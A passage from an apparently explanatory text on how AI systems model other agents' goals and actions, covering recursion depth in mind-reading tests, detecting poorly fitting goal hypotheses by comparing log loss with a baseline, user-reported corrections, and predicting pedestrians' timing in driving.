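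Most tests of language models leave out this decision. Wagner and colleagues asked models how many layers of "she thinks that he thinks" each question in two common tests required, and GPT-4o was nearly always right. But the wording of the questions makes the required depth obvious, and it is rarely obvious in everyday life. A machine could track how reliable its goal-based and action-level predictions have recently been and give more weight to the more reliable kind, as people did with their strategies in Charpentier and colleagues' experiment.

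### How can it tell that the assumed goals don't fit?

An observer can be almost certain of an agent's goal and still be wrong about how the agent behaves. In the earlier example, the observer became almost certain of goal A even though the agent stepped left only 60 per cent of the time and the planner predicted 80 per cent. The observer's confidence meant only that A explained the steps better than B, the only alternative.

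Checking the predictions would reveal the problem. If the planner were right, its average log loss would be about 0.50 per step. With the agent stepping left 60 per cent of the time, it is

−(0.6 × log 0.8 + 0.4 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.78,

which is worse than the 0.69 from giving left and right equal chances. A machine that compares its goal-based predictions with a simple baseline like this can notice that none of its assumed goals fits well. TBS doesn't make this check. It always uses the specialist for the closest group, even if the partner is unlike any of them.

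Detecting a mistake doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the plain predictor compared its past predictions with what the other agent had done and revised its beliefs accordingly. Its accuracy still didn't improve in the competitive tasks, because both agents were revising in the same way.

Sometimes the other person can point out the mistake. In *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Kim, Islam and Goel describe an AI agent that introduces students in an online course to each other. If a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, the agent may record Seoul as their current location and recommend the wrong people. When the student objects, the system traces the mistake to the step that caused it, corrects its record and explains what it changed. This works only if the person notices the mistake and is willing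 to report it, which an opponent in a game would have no reason to do.

### When does the exact action matter?

The agents in Yuan and colleagues' competitive tasks knew each other's goal, which was to collect all the targets. They failed when they didn't know which target the other would choose at that moment. Theory of Scene solved this by assigning particular targets to each role.

A driver may know that a pedestrian wants to reach the shop across the road without knowing whether she will step off the kerb in the next second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in that time. If she walks at 1.4 metres a second and sets off one second earlier than the driver expected, she will be 1.4 metres further into the road, which could put her in front of the car. Even a driver who predicts her route very accurately also needs to predict when she will cross.

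The driver also has to predict how the car and a pedestrian will affect each other's movements, because the pedestrian may wait if the car keeps going and cross if it slows down. MotionLM's forecasts put two road users in the same place more often when Seff and colleagues stopped the forecasts from influencing one another.
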